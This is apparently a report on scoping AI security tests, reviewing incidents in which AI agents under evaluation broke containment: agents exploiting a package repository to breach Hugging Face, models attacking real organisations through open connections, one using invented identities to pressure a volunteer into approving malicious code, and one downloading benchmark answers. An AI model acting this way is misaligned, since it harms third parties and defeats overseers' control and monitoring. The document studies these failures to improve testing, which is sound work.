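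OpenAI is more explicit about a gap in its monitoring. It already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but focused it on the models its staff used for programming, not on research workloads such as this evaluation. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot verify this claim, and it is easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened.

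The exclusion of production filters was deliberate and documented. OpenAI later found that its models were far less likely to attack infrastructure under ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness, but a test under those conditions would have measured something different. The missing monitoring is harder to justify because, unlike a filter that blocks an agent, an alarm that alerts staff doesn't have to change the test's result.

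An alarm would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers an alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders on June 27 would have had to stop the run, because they had confirmed the activity was real.

### Flaws that nobody knew about

OpenAI emphasises that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the repository. This is a good defence against the charge that OpenAI failed to install a patch, because JFrog had not yet written one. A penetration tester who checked the repository for known weaknesses could have found nothing wrong with it.

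This defence is weaker for the barrier as a whole. The agents did not need to exploit a flaw to set up their first message board, because OpenAI had given them a shared login with write access to the repository. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of forbidden internet access in May, and on July 5 they found that agents had taken over the repository. The staff repaired the weaknesses they knew about and connected a rebuilt copy. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached a public website.

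An assumed-breach test, like the one CISA ran at the water utility, could have revealed the danger without testers having to find the flaws. They would have started with full control of the repository and tried to reach the internet from it. If they had succeeded, OpenAI would have learned that its isolation depended on a single program having no serious flaws. It could then have restricted the repository's connections so that even an agent in control of it could reach only a few approved sites.

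Similarly, OpenAI now treats no single control as fully reliable. It has removed Artifactory from this research environment and now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work.

On July 19, the agents also took control of one of OpenAI's machines through a weakness in its operating system that had recently been made public. This happened after the attack on Hugging Face and played no part in it, but it shows that the environment also had weaknesses that an ordinary security scan might have caught.

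### An inquiry that stopped on July 13

OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen beforehand.

OpenAI set the inquiry's dates as June 26 to July 13. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to the repository on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. But nearly all the material the investigators read came from July 7 or later. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13, which fits the material but not the agreed dates.

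The inquiry covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and how they worked together. Six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was reasonable because many of the tasks seem to have been impossible, but the answer could also make the models look less at fault.

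The investigation's terms excluded the agents' behaviour in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own network. They also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and how OpenAI had responded. The June 27 alert fell within the period under investigation, but the investigators' questions did not cover why the run continued.

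The inquiry was thus scoped much like a model-level test. It described the agents in detail, but assessing the environment that failed to contain them was outside its scope. For that, readers depend on OpenAI's description of its own network and staff.

METR nevertheless praised the arrangement as an excellent precedent, with good reason. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and let them question nine of its researchers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when the investigators found gaps in the data. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material.

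OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report points out. METR also acknowledges that it worried other companies might not invite investigators in after their own incidents if it treated OpenAI harshly, and that this concern influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but this influence is a reason to give its praise less weight than its findings.

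Forlini criticised OpenAI's report for omitting the agents' prompt. The prompt matters because it could have specified which systems the agents were allowed to attack.

### Three open connections

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. All three happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers.

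Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, although its instructions stated that it had none. Neither company had noticed the open connection. One model attacked a real business that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the business's data. Another published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. A third scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into one company, but stopped after it concluded that the company was real.

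The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic could also have missed them in a spot check, because the three cases involved only six runs. Someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six.

Anthropic's search relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August while collecting material for an independent inquiry by METR. They included a fourth break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in the first search, and found no other case as serious.

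Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's inquiry than OpenAI did. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, and METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. OpenAI's narrower inquiry had the advantage of speed, since its results appeared about six weeks after the attack.

Meta reported a similar case on August 5. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to Cyber Daily, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had used the open connection to exploit a flaw in another company's systems and made several changes there. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, the isolated space where it was supposed to work.

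Irregular's description is accurate but not very reassuring. Anthropic and Meta relied on the same supplier for isolation, so one mistake affected both. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta questioning its containment and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. A developer that removes safeguards needs to know that the containment works, even if another company built it.

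A test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did less damage. Frontier Security, which ran the test, disclosed the incident. The Next Web (2026) reports that Frontier used benchmark software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and that a misconfiguration left the internet connection open. The model downloaded the answers from a public website and did not attack anyone.

Frontier said it had not intended to allow internet access. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* quotes a response that users are responsible for configuring the software and can consult detailed guidance. Both positions are understandable, but they left a gap because Frontier expected the software to block outside connections, while its makers expected users to check. Moonshot could have done little about it, because anyone can download Kimi K3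 and run it on their own machines.

A technician could probably have found the problem in the Anthropic, Meta and Kimi tests within minutes by trying to open an outside website from inside the environment. That check would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the containers had no direct internet connection but could reach the internet through another service.

### A risk that AISI had accepted

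AISI, which tests advanced models for the British government, had its own incident in July. It had deliberately left the internet connection open so agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

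AISI had judged this level of access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The people involved knew about the connection and who was responsible for it, but the decision had become out of date, much as a penetration test does when a company changes its software.

General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, up to three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. It is now adding some and will require a specific reason for allowing internet access.

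| Tester | Did it intend to allow internet access? | How agents got online | What they did outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only through controlled services | Exploited flaws in a package repository | Broke into Hugging Face and used accounts elsewhere |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | No | Used a connection left open by mistake | Broke into several organisations' systems |
| Meta, with Irregular | No | Used a connection left open by mistake | Broke into one company's systems |
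| Frontier Security, with Kimi K3 | No | Used a connection left open by mistake | Downloaded the answers |
| AISI | Yes | Used the connection provided | Tried to deceive people and spread malicious code |

A mistake in a test's setup can also distort the result even if nothing escapes the test environment. Suppose a tester accidentally gives a model extra access to a simulated company network at the start, and the model then takes over the whole network. The result would still be evidence of the model's skill, but it would not establish how often the model would have succeeded without the extra access. Readers could allow for the error only if the tester disclosed it along with the result.

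### Rules of engagement for a model

A human penetration tester receives a list of permitted targets and knows to leave other systems alone. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions were to find a hidden piece of information, but they did not specify which systems it could search. AISI likewise did not tell its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that safety-trained models needed that instruction.

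Anthropic first thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, since Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic changed its assessment and concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

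Anthropic's later experiments suggest that better instructions would help with some models more than others. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue an attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 mostly continued until it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic recreated this kind of exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models misbehaved in about 30 percent of cases. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict behaviour on real systems.

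The model and the environment therefore both needed testing. Working isolation would have prevented all four incidents, even with a reckless model. But Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how reckless the models could be, because no test combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. A developer that tested only the isolation would still not know what the model might do if the isolation failed.

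### Australia's guidance for test environments

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, issued a notice about the Hugging Face incident three days after OpenAI disclosed it. On November 12, the agency published guidance for organisations that test what AI agents can do in cyber security, especially with safeguards reduced or switched off.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* recommends starting with a threat model of how agents could misuse their tools, permissions or network access. For OpenAI's evaluation, this would have meant treating the package repository as a possible target. The guidance also recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials, whereas OpenAI had given many agents the same login. It further recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures and warns against relying solely on prompts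 or a model's built-in safeguards.

The guidance uses "testing harness" more broadly than most AI developers do, to include monitoring, working procedures and supporting infrastructure as well as the software that runs the agent. Under that definition, a team that secured the containers but ignored the repository would have left part of the harness unsecured.

The guidance states that it does not cover production environments, where organisations deploy agents. This exclusion is helpful because the guidance directs readers to another guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), for the wider risks of developing and running agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote that guide with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

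Some environments don't clearly fall under either guide. OpenAI's agents first misused the repository in May, while they were training on ordinary office and research tasks. This training was neither a test of hacking skill nor a product in use, so a security team that read only the November guidance could reasonably have decided that it did not apply. Yet the training runs and the later evaluations used the same kind of repository, and agents that had trained while the first message board was available built another in July.

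## How can a scope be drawn so that its gaps are seen and owned?

A team that started from the harm of agents breaking into other people's computers would have had to follow every connection leading out of OpenAI's network, including the package repository. It would not have needed to ask which Australian guide applied.

European bank tests already start from the work that must not stop, and the drone war game started from the losses to prevent. The company with the email assistant could do something similar with a few meetings and a spreadsheet.

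### From one harm to a list of names

The company first writes down a harm in terms a tester could recognise, such as "someone reads an employee's mail without permission". "The assistant is unsafe" is too vague for anyone to tell whether a test had found it. Other harms, such as bad advice to a distressed employee, need separate lists because they happen in different ways and may involve no attacker.

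Next, before anyone discusses a price, the company traces how the harm could occur through all six layers, from instructions planted in an email to a takeover of the server's firmware. Mail also leaves the company whenever the application sends a message to the model's provider, so the provider's servers belong on the list even though the company cannot attack them. The list should also include anything meant to protect or isolate the system. OpenAI probably thought of its repository as a barrier, so a list of likely targets could have omitted it.

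The company then assigns a named tester to each part and to each connection that an attack would cross. Connections need their own rows because two teams can cover five layers and still leave most of the connections between those layers untested. The company can start with the pairs of layers that appear in the attacks it has traced, and does not have to test all 15.

Whatever remains is an exclusion, which needs a reason and an owner. The owner should be someone who can act on the gap, such as by paying for a test, asking a supplier for evidence or switching a feature off. The testing firm is a poor choice because it has no such power over the product. A whole department, such as security, is also a poor choice because everyone in it may assume a colleague is dealing with the problem.

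Finally, the company decides which changes will trigger another test. Testing once a year is not enough, since a programmer can change the assistant's standing instructions in minutes.

| Part or connection | How it could expose mail | Who tests it, or why nobody does | Owner | Test again when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards (layers 1 and 2) | The model follows instructions in a hostile email | AI specialist, 4 days | Product manager | The model or its instructions change |
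| Model to application (1 to 3) | The page loads a picture whose address contains private text | AI specialist and web tester together, 3 days each | Lead programmer | The assistant gains a tool or a new way to display answers |
| Application to mailboxes (3 to 4) | A trainee's search finds the director's mail | Web tester, 3 days | Lead programmer | Permission rules change |
| Rented servers (5) | An intruder uses a stolen administrator's key | Network tester, 4 days | Head of IT | Server software or settings change |
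| The copy used for testing | A test attack reaches real mail or the internet | Network tester, 1 day, before the other tests | Head of IT | Anyone rebuilds the copy |
| Hostile emails in Malay | The filter misses instructions it would catch in English | Nobody until March, because no tester reads Malay | Product manager | A Malay-speaking tester joins |
| Model provider's servers | An intruder copies messages sent to the model | Nobody, because the provider has not given permission | Head of purchasing, who will ask for a summary of the provider's tests | The contract comes up for renewal |
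| Firmware and hardware (6) | An intruder takes over a server from beneath its operating system | Nobody, because the cloud provider owns the machines | Head of IT, who will ask the cloud provider who tests them | The company changes provider or type of server |

Suppose the manager now finds the test too expensive and removes the four days on the servers. The row stays in the table, and its entry changes to "Nobody, to save money". The manager may be right to make the cut, but the head of IT can see it and object.

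The table includes only attacks that somebody thought of. It would probably not have included EchoLeak's relay through Microsoft Teams, so the company should give the testers a few days to follow up on whatever they find. An owner might also accept a gap without understanding it. Because the completed table would be useful to an attacker, the company might give customers only a summary that includes the exclusions that affect them.

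### What OWASP's manual requires

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on October 20, 2026. The manual describes a procedure for any AI red team and covers applications and agents as well as models. It divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface (everything an attacker could reach), exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

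Teams set the scope in the first phase. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, they use that phase to define their objectives, assemble the right mix of skills and set the rules. The manual is voluntary, so these requirements apply only if a team chooses to follow it or a client writes it into a contract.

An earlier OWASP guide (2025) has a chapter on scope and separate checklists for evaluating the model, the implementation, the whole system, and runtime behaviour, including people and agents. The company's table is arranged around a harm, which makes missing connections easier to see. The company could also use the checklists to look for missing layers, since they are arranged by part.

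The order of the manual's phases could cause trouble, because teams plan the scope in the first phase but do not map what an attacker could reach until the third. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a more general guide, also places scoping before the step in which testers learn about the system. This order makes sense because testers need permission before they probe anything, but a scope set that early depends heavily on what the client remembered to mention. If testers then discover an old video converter that nobody had listed, the parties must either reopen the agreement or leave the converter out without documenting the exclusion.

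The company can reduce this problem by tracing attacks from its own diagrams before it agrees on a scope, which requires no outside permission. It should still set a date to revise the table after the mapping phase.

### One team or two?

Covering the table's second row takes both an AI specialist and a web tester. Sinha and colleagues would go further and make AI red teaming a specialised branch of security red teaming, partly because extending existing security arrangements to AI should be faster and cheaper than inventing new ones. Security teams already have rules of engagement, methods for imitating particular attackers, well-maintained tools and an accepted way to report flaws. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Sinha and colleagues also note that security teams have already adapted to the internet,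 cloud services and internet-connected devices.

Sinha and colleagues think security teams can cope even with AI flaws that have no known fix. Engineers have no general fix for Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too widely used to replace. In both cases, they block specific attacks where they can and add other layers of defence. They could do the same for a model that sometimes obeys planted instructions.

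Supporters of separation want dedicated centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate bug bounties with their own rules. Their case is strongest on reporting. A security team usually expects a report to identify a faulty product and something its maker can repair. A prompt that works one time in twenty on models from four developers does not fit that expectation well. Each developer might block the exact wording and close the report, even though a reworded prompt would still work. A specialist centre could alert all four developers and track the underlying weakness.

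Sinha and colleagues accept some of this. They would record an unfixable weakness as a class, with specific attacks listed under it. They would also allow more time and involve more parties before disclosure. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether existing institutions can handle these differences or whether AI needs new ones.

Harms to people are harder for a security team to cover. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists about mental harm, and chemists or virologists about weapons. They also recommend protecting testers from disturbing material and supporting them afterwards. Majumdar and colleagues want policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the product's field to take part. A team that needs all these people depends on other disciplines besides computer security, so it is less obvious that security specialists should lead it.

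Neither side has good evidence that its arrangement finds more flaws. Sinha and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not compare joint teams with separate ones. Microsoft's outdated video program is not good evidence either, since an ordinary security test might have found it. Researchers could compare the arrangements fairly by planting the same flaws in several copies of a product, including some flaws that need both skills to exploit, and giving a joint team and a pair of separate teams the same number of days. The joint team would probably do better on a chain like EchoLeak, but it might miss subtle faults in the model if its members spent less time testing the model.

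The company with the email assistant need not wait for such a trial. It can keep two specialist teams if one person is responsible for the whole table and the teams work together on the connection between the model and the application. It can also keep two reporting channels if each forwards what it cannot handle and tells the finder who now has the report.

### The price of a wider test

The table divides 18 days of work among five items. The AI specialist has four days for the model and its safeguards, but would have had all 18 if the company had spent them only there. Giving up that depth makes sense if the model team's results depend heavily on what the application does with an answer.

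Testing a complete agent is especially expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, who warned that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Someone who tests only the model may therefore misjudge what the agent can do. But methods for testing the whole agent are still developing, and results from different methods are hard to compare.

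Deep access to a developer takes even more work. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. The staff time comes to roughly 28 person-weeks on one subject, nearly eight times the 18 days in the email assistant's table.

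In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident like the one at Hugging Face could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. To find the cause, they might also need to run experiments in which they remove parts of the training data. An ordinary customer could not arrange any of this without the developer's help.

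Wider access creates security risks, because an intruder could get in through any tester's laptop or login. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to ask why an evaluator needs a particular file, even if it might also ask to protect itself from embarrassment.

### Who answers for an untested part?

The contract between a client and its testers usually settles who is responsible for what. Sinha and colleagues say the client should also give good-faith testers reasonable legal protection. A testing firm that followed the email assistant's table would not be responsible for a break-in through the firmware. But if the firm had noticed a missing row while the company was drawing up the table, it should have told the company.

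The law can impose duties that a contract between client and tester does not remove. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer who uses the system professionally. The company buys its model from another firm but builds the assistant and uses it under its own name, so it is both the system's provider and its deployer.

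| Role under the AI Act | In the email assistant | Main duties that bear on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The firm that supplies the model | Document the model and inform those who build on it (Article 53). If the model poses "systemic risk", also red-team it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it and its physical infrastructure (Article 55) |
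| Provider of a high-risk system | The company, if it gives the assistant a high-risk purpose | Manage risks and test the system (Article 9); make it suitably accurate, robust and secure (Article 15) |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The company, as the assistant's user | Follow the instructions for use, assign people to oversee the system and monitor it (Article 26) |

The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that lead to a systemic-risk classification if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to adequately protect their physical infrastructure, such as servers, but it explicitly requires adversarial testing only for the model.

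The company may not learn much about the provider's tests either. Under Annex XI, the provider of a systemic-risk model has to describe its red teaming in documents that authorities can request. Annex XII, which lists the minimum information the provider must give companies that build on its model, does not include red-team results, so the head of purchasing in the email assistant's table has to negotiate for them.

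An ordinary email assistant would probably not count as high-risk, though it could if the company used it to screen job applicants or judge employees' performance. Article 25 would then require a written agreement with suppliers about the information, technical access and help that the company needs. The rules for high-risk systems take effect later than those for models.

For an ordinary assistant, the AI Act leaves much of the testing of layers 3 to 5 to the company's judgement. Data-protection law fills part of this gap, because mailboxes contain much personal data. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires security that matches the risk, including, where appropriate, regular tests of how well the protections work. The company has this duty even if nobody there has been named as an owner in a table.

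### Does the AI Act cover an escape from a test?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model or system before it goes on the market or into service. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exclusion puts such testing outside the Act.

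The text gives them some support. The unreleased research model that OpenAI holds mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion fits the exclusion fairly well. The exclusion does not apply to testing "in real world conditions". The agents attacked real computers, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an escape does not fit that definition well.

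There are also good arguments for reading the exclusion narrowly. It covers only activity before a model goes on the market, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, is a commercial model. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may come from developing them, as well as from selling and using them. That duty would have little effect if the law covered nothing before release. The narrow reading therefore seems more convincing for a model already on sale than for a research prototype that its developer never intended to release.

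Even a broad reading of the exclusion would not make a break-in lawful. Article 2(8) requires research and testing to comply with other EU law, and national laws against computer intrusion are separate from the AI Act. The dispute matters mostly for prevention. If the exclusion applies, the AI Act might give regulators no power over how a developer isolates an unreleased model, even though the developer may have switched off the model's safeguards at that stage.

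### Audits in Illinois from 2028

Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in a US state.

Auditors can find a gap in scope only if they look beyond the developer's own list. If they compared the developer's conduct only with its safety framework, they could find that it had kept every promise even if the framework omitted test environments. Their report would be more useful if it also listed the systems they had not examined and the person at the company responsible for each.

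Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra worries that plans for auditing are ahead of the science. The problem is less severe for infrastructure, because an auditor can check whether a container can reach the internet without first determining what goals an AI system might have. Auditors could start with such checks while researchers work on the harder questions.

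### Evaluators inside the developer

Some developers have begun giving outside evaluators access to their offices and internal systems. Until recently, evaluators often received a model only shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests that late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, had been preparing to do embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But its point about timing is sound, because OpenAI's agents first misused the package repository during training.

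In October 2026, six METR employees began working at Anthropic with company laptops, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, although the METR employees are there at the company's invitation.

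Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what belongs in them. Сизов (2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture as examples in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

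Two recent METR reports had different terms for access and redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review altogether, but it removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the evaluators had much deeper access, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing.

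Deeper access lets an evaluator learn more, including things the company may want to keep secret. Readers of the November assessment can't see the evidence, so they have to rely more on METR's judgement. The assessment is also not a fair test of how the narrower redaction categories Anthropic described in October will work, because Anthropic had a broader right to redact in that case.

On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations. Their assignments are more specific than METR's at Anthropic. One concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

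| Assessor | What it may examine | What it may publish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices, using internal tools | Its own assessments, without a company veto | Redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls during training, testing and internal use | Two reports | Selected models and data; restricted contact with staff |
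| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its findings, subject to redactions | Covers one training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected tests of model behaviour, transcripts and a handful of models | A report on released models | No published results on internal-only models |

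METR can choose its own priorities within the training run it examines and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It has also reached a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to assess those monitors again. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That work may still make models safer, but it gives outsiders less independent information.

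A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

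Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets the terms for a six-week assessment starting in early December 2026. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the work and will report which requests OpenAI refused. The public will not see results about internal-only models, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. This lets people with authority over the company act on the findings, although outsiders cannot check whether they do.

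Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access falls short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

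The criticism of staff access is more serious for scoping. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' transcripts would not have explained why OpenAI's on-call staff advised on June 27 that the run did not have to stop, but talking to the staff or searching their messages might have.

None of the four assignments, as OpenAI describes them, includes an attempt to break into the company's servers, package repositories or firmware. This limit is reasonable for specialists in model behaviour, and other teams may test those parts. Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess, and Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers should therefore learn about some of the gaps, but neither organisation has said its report will name the person at OpenAI responsible for them.
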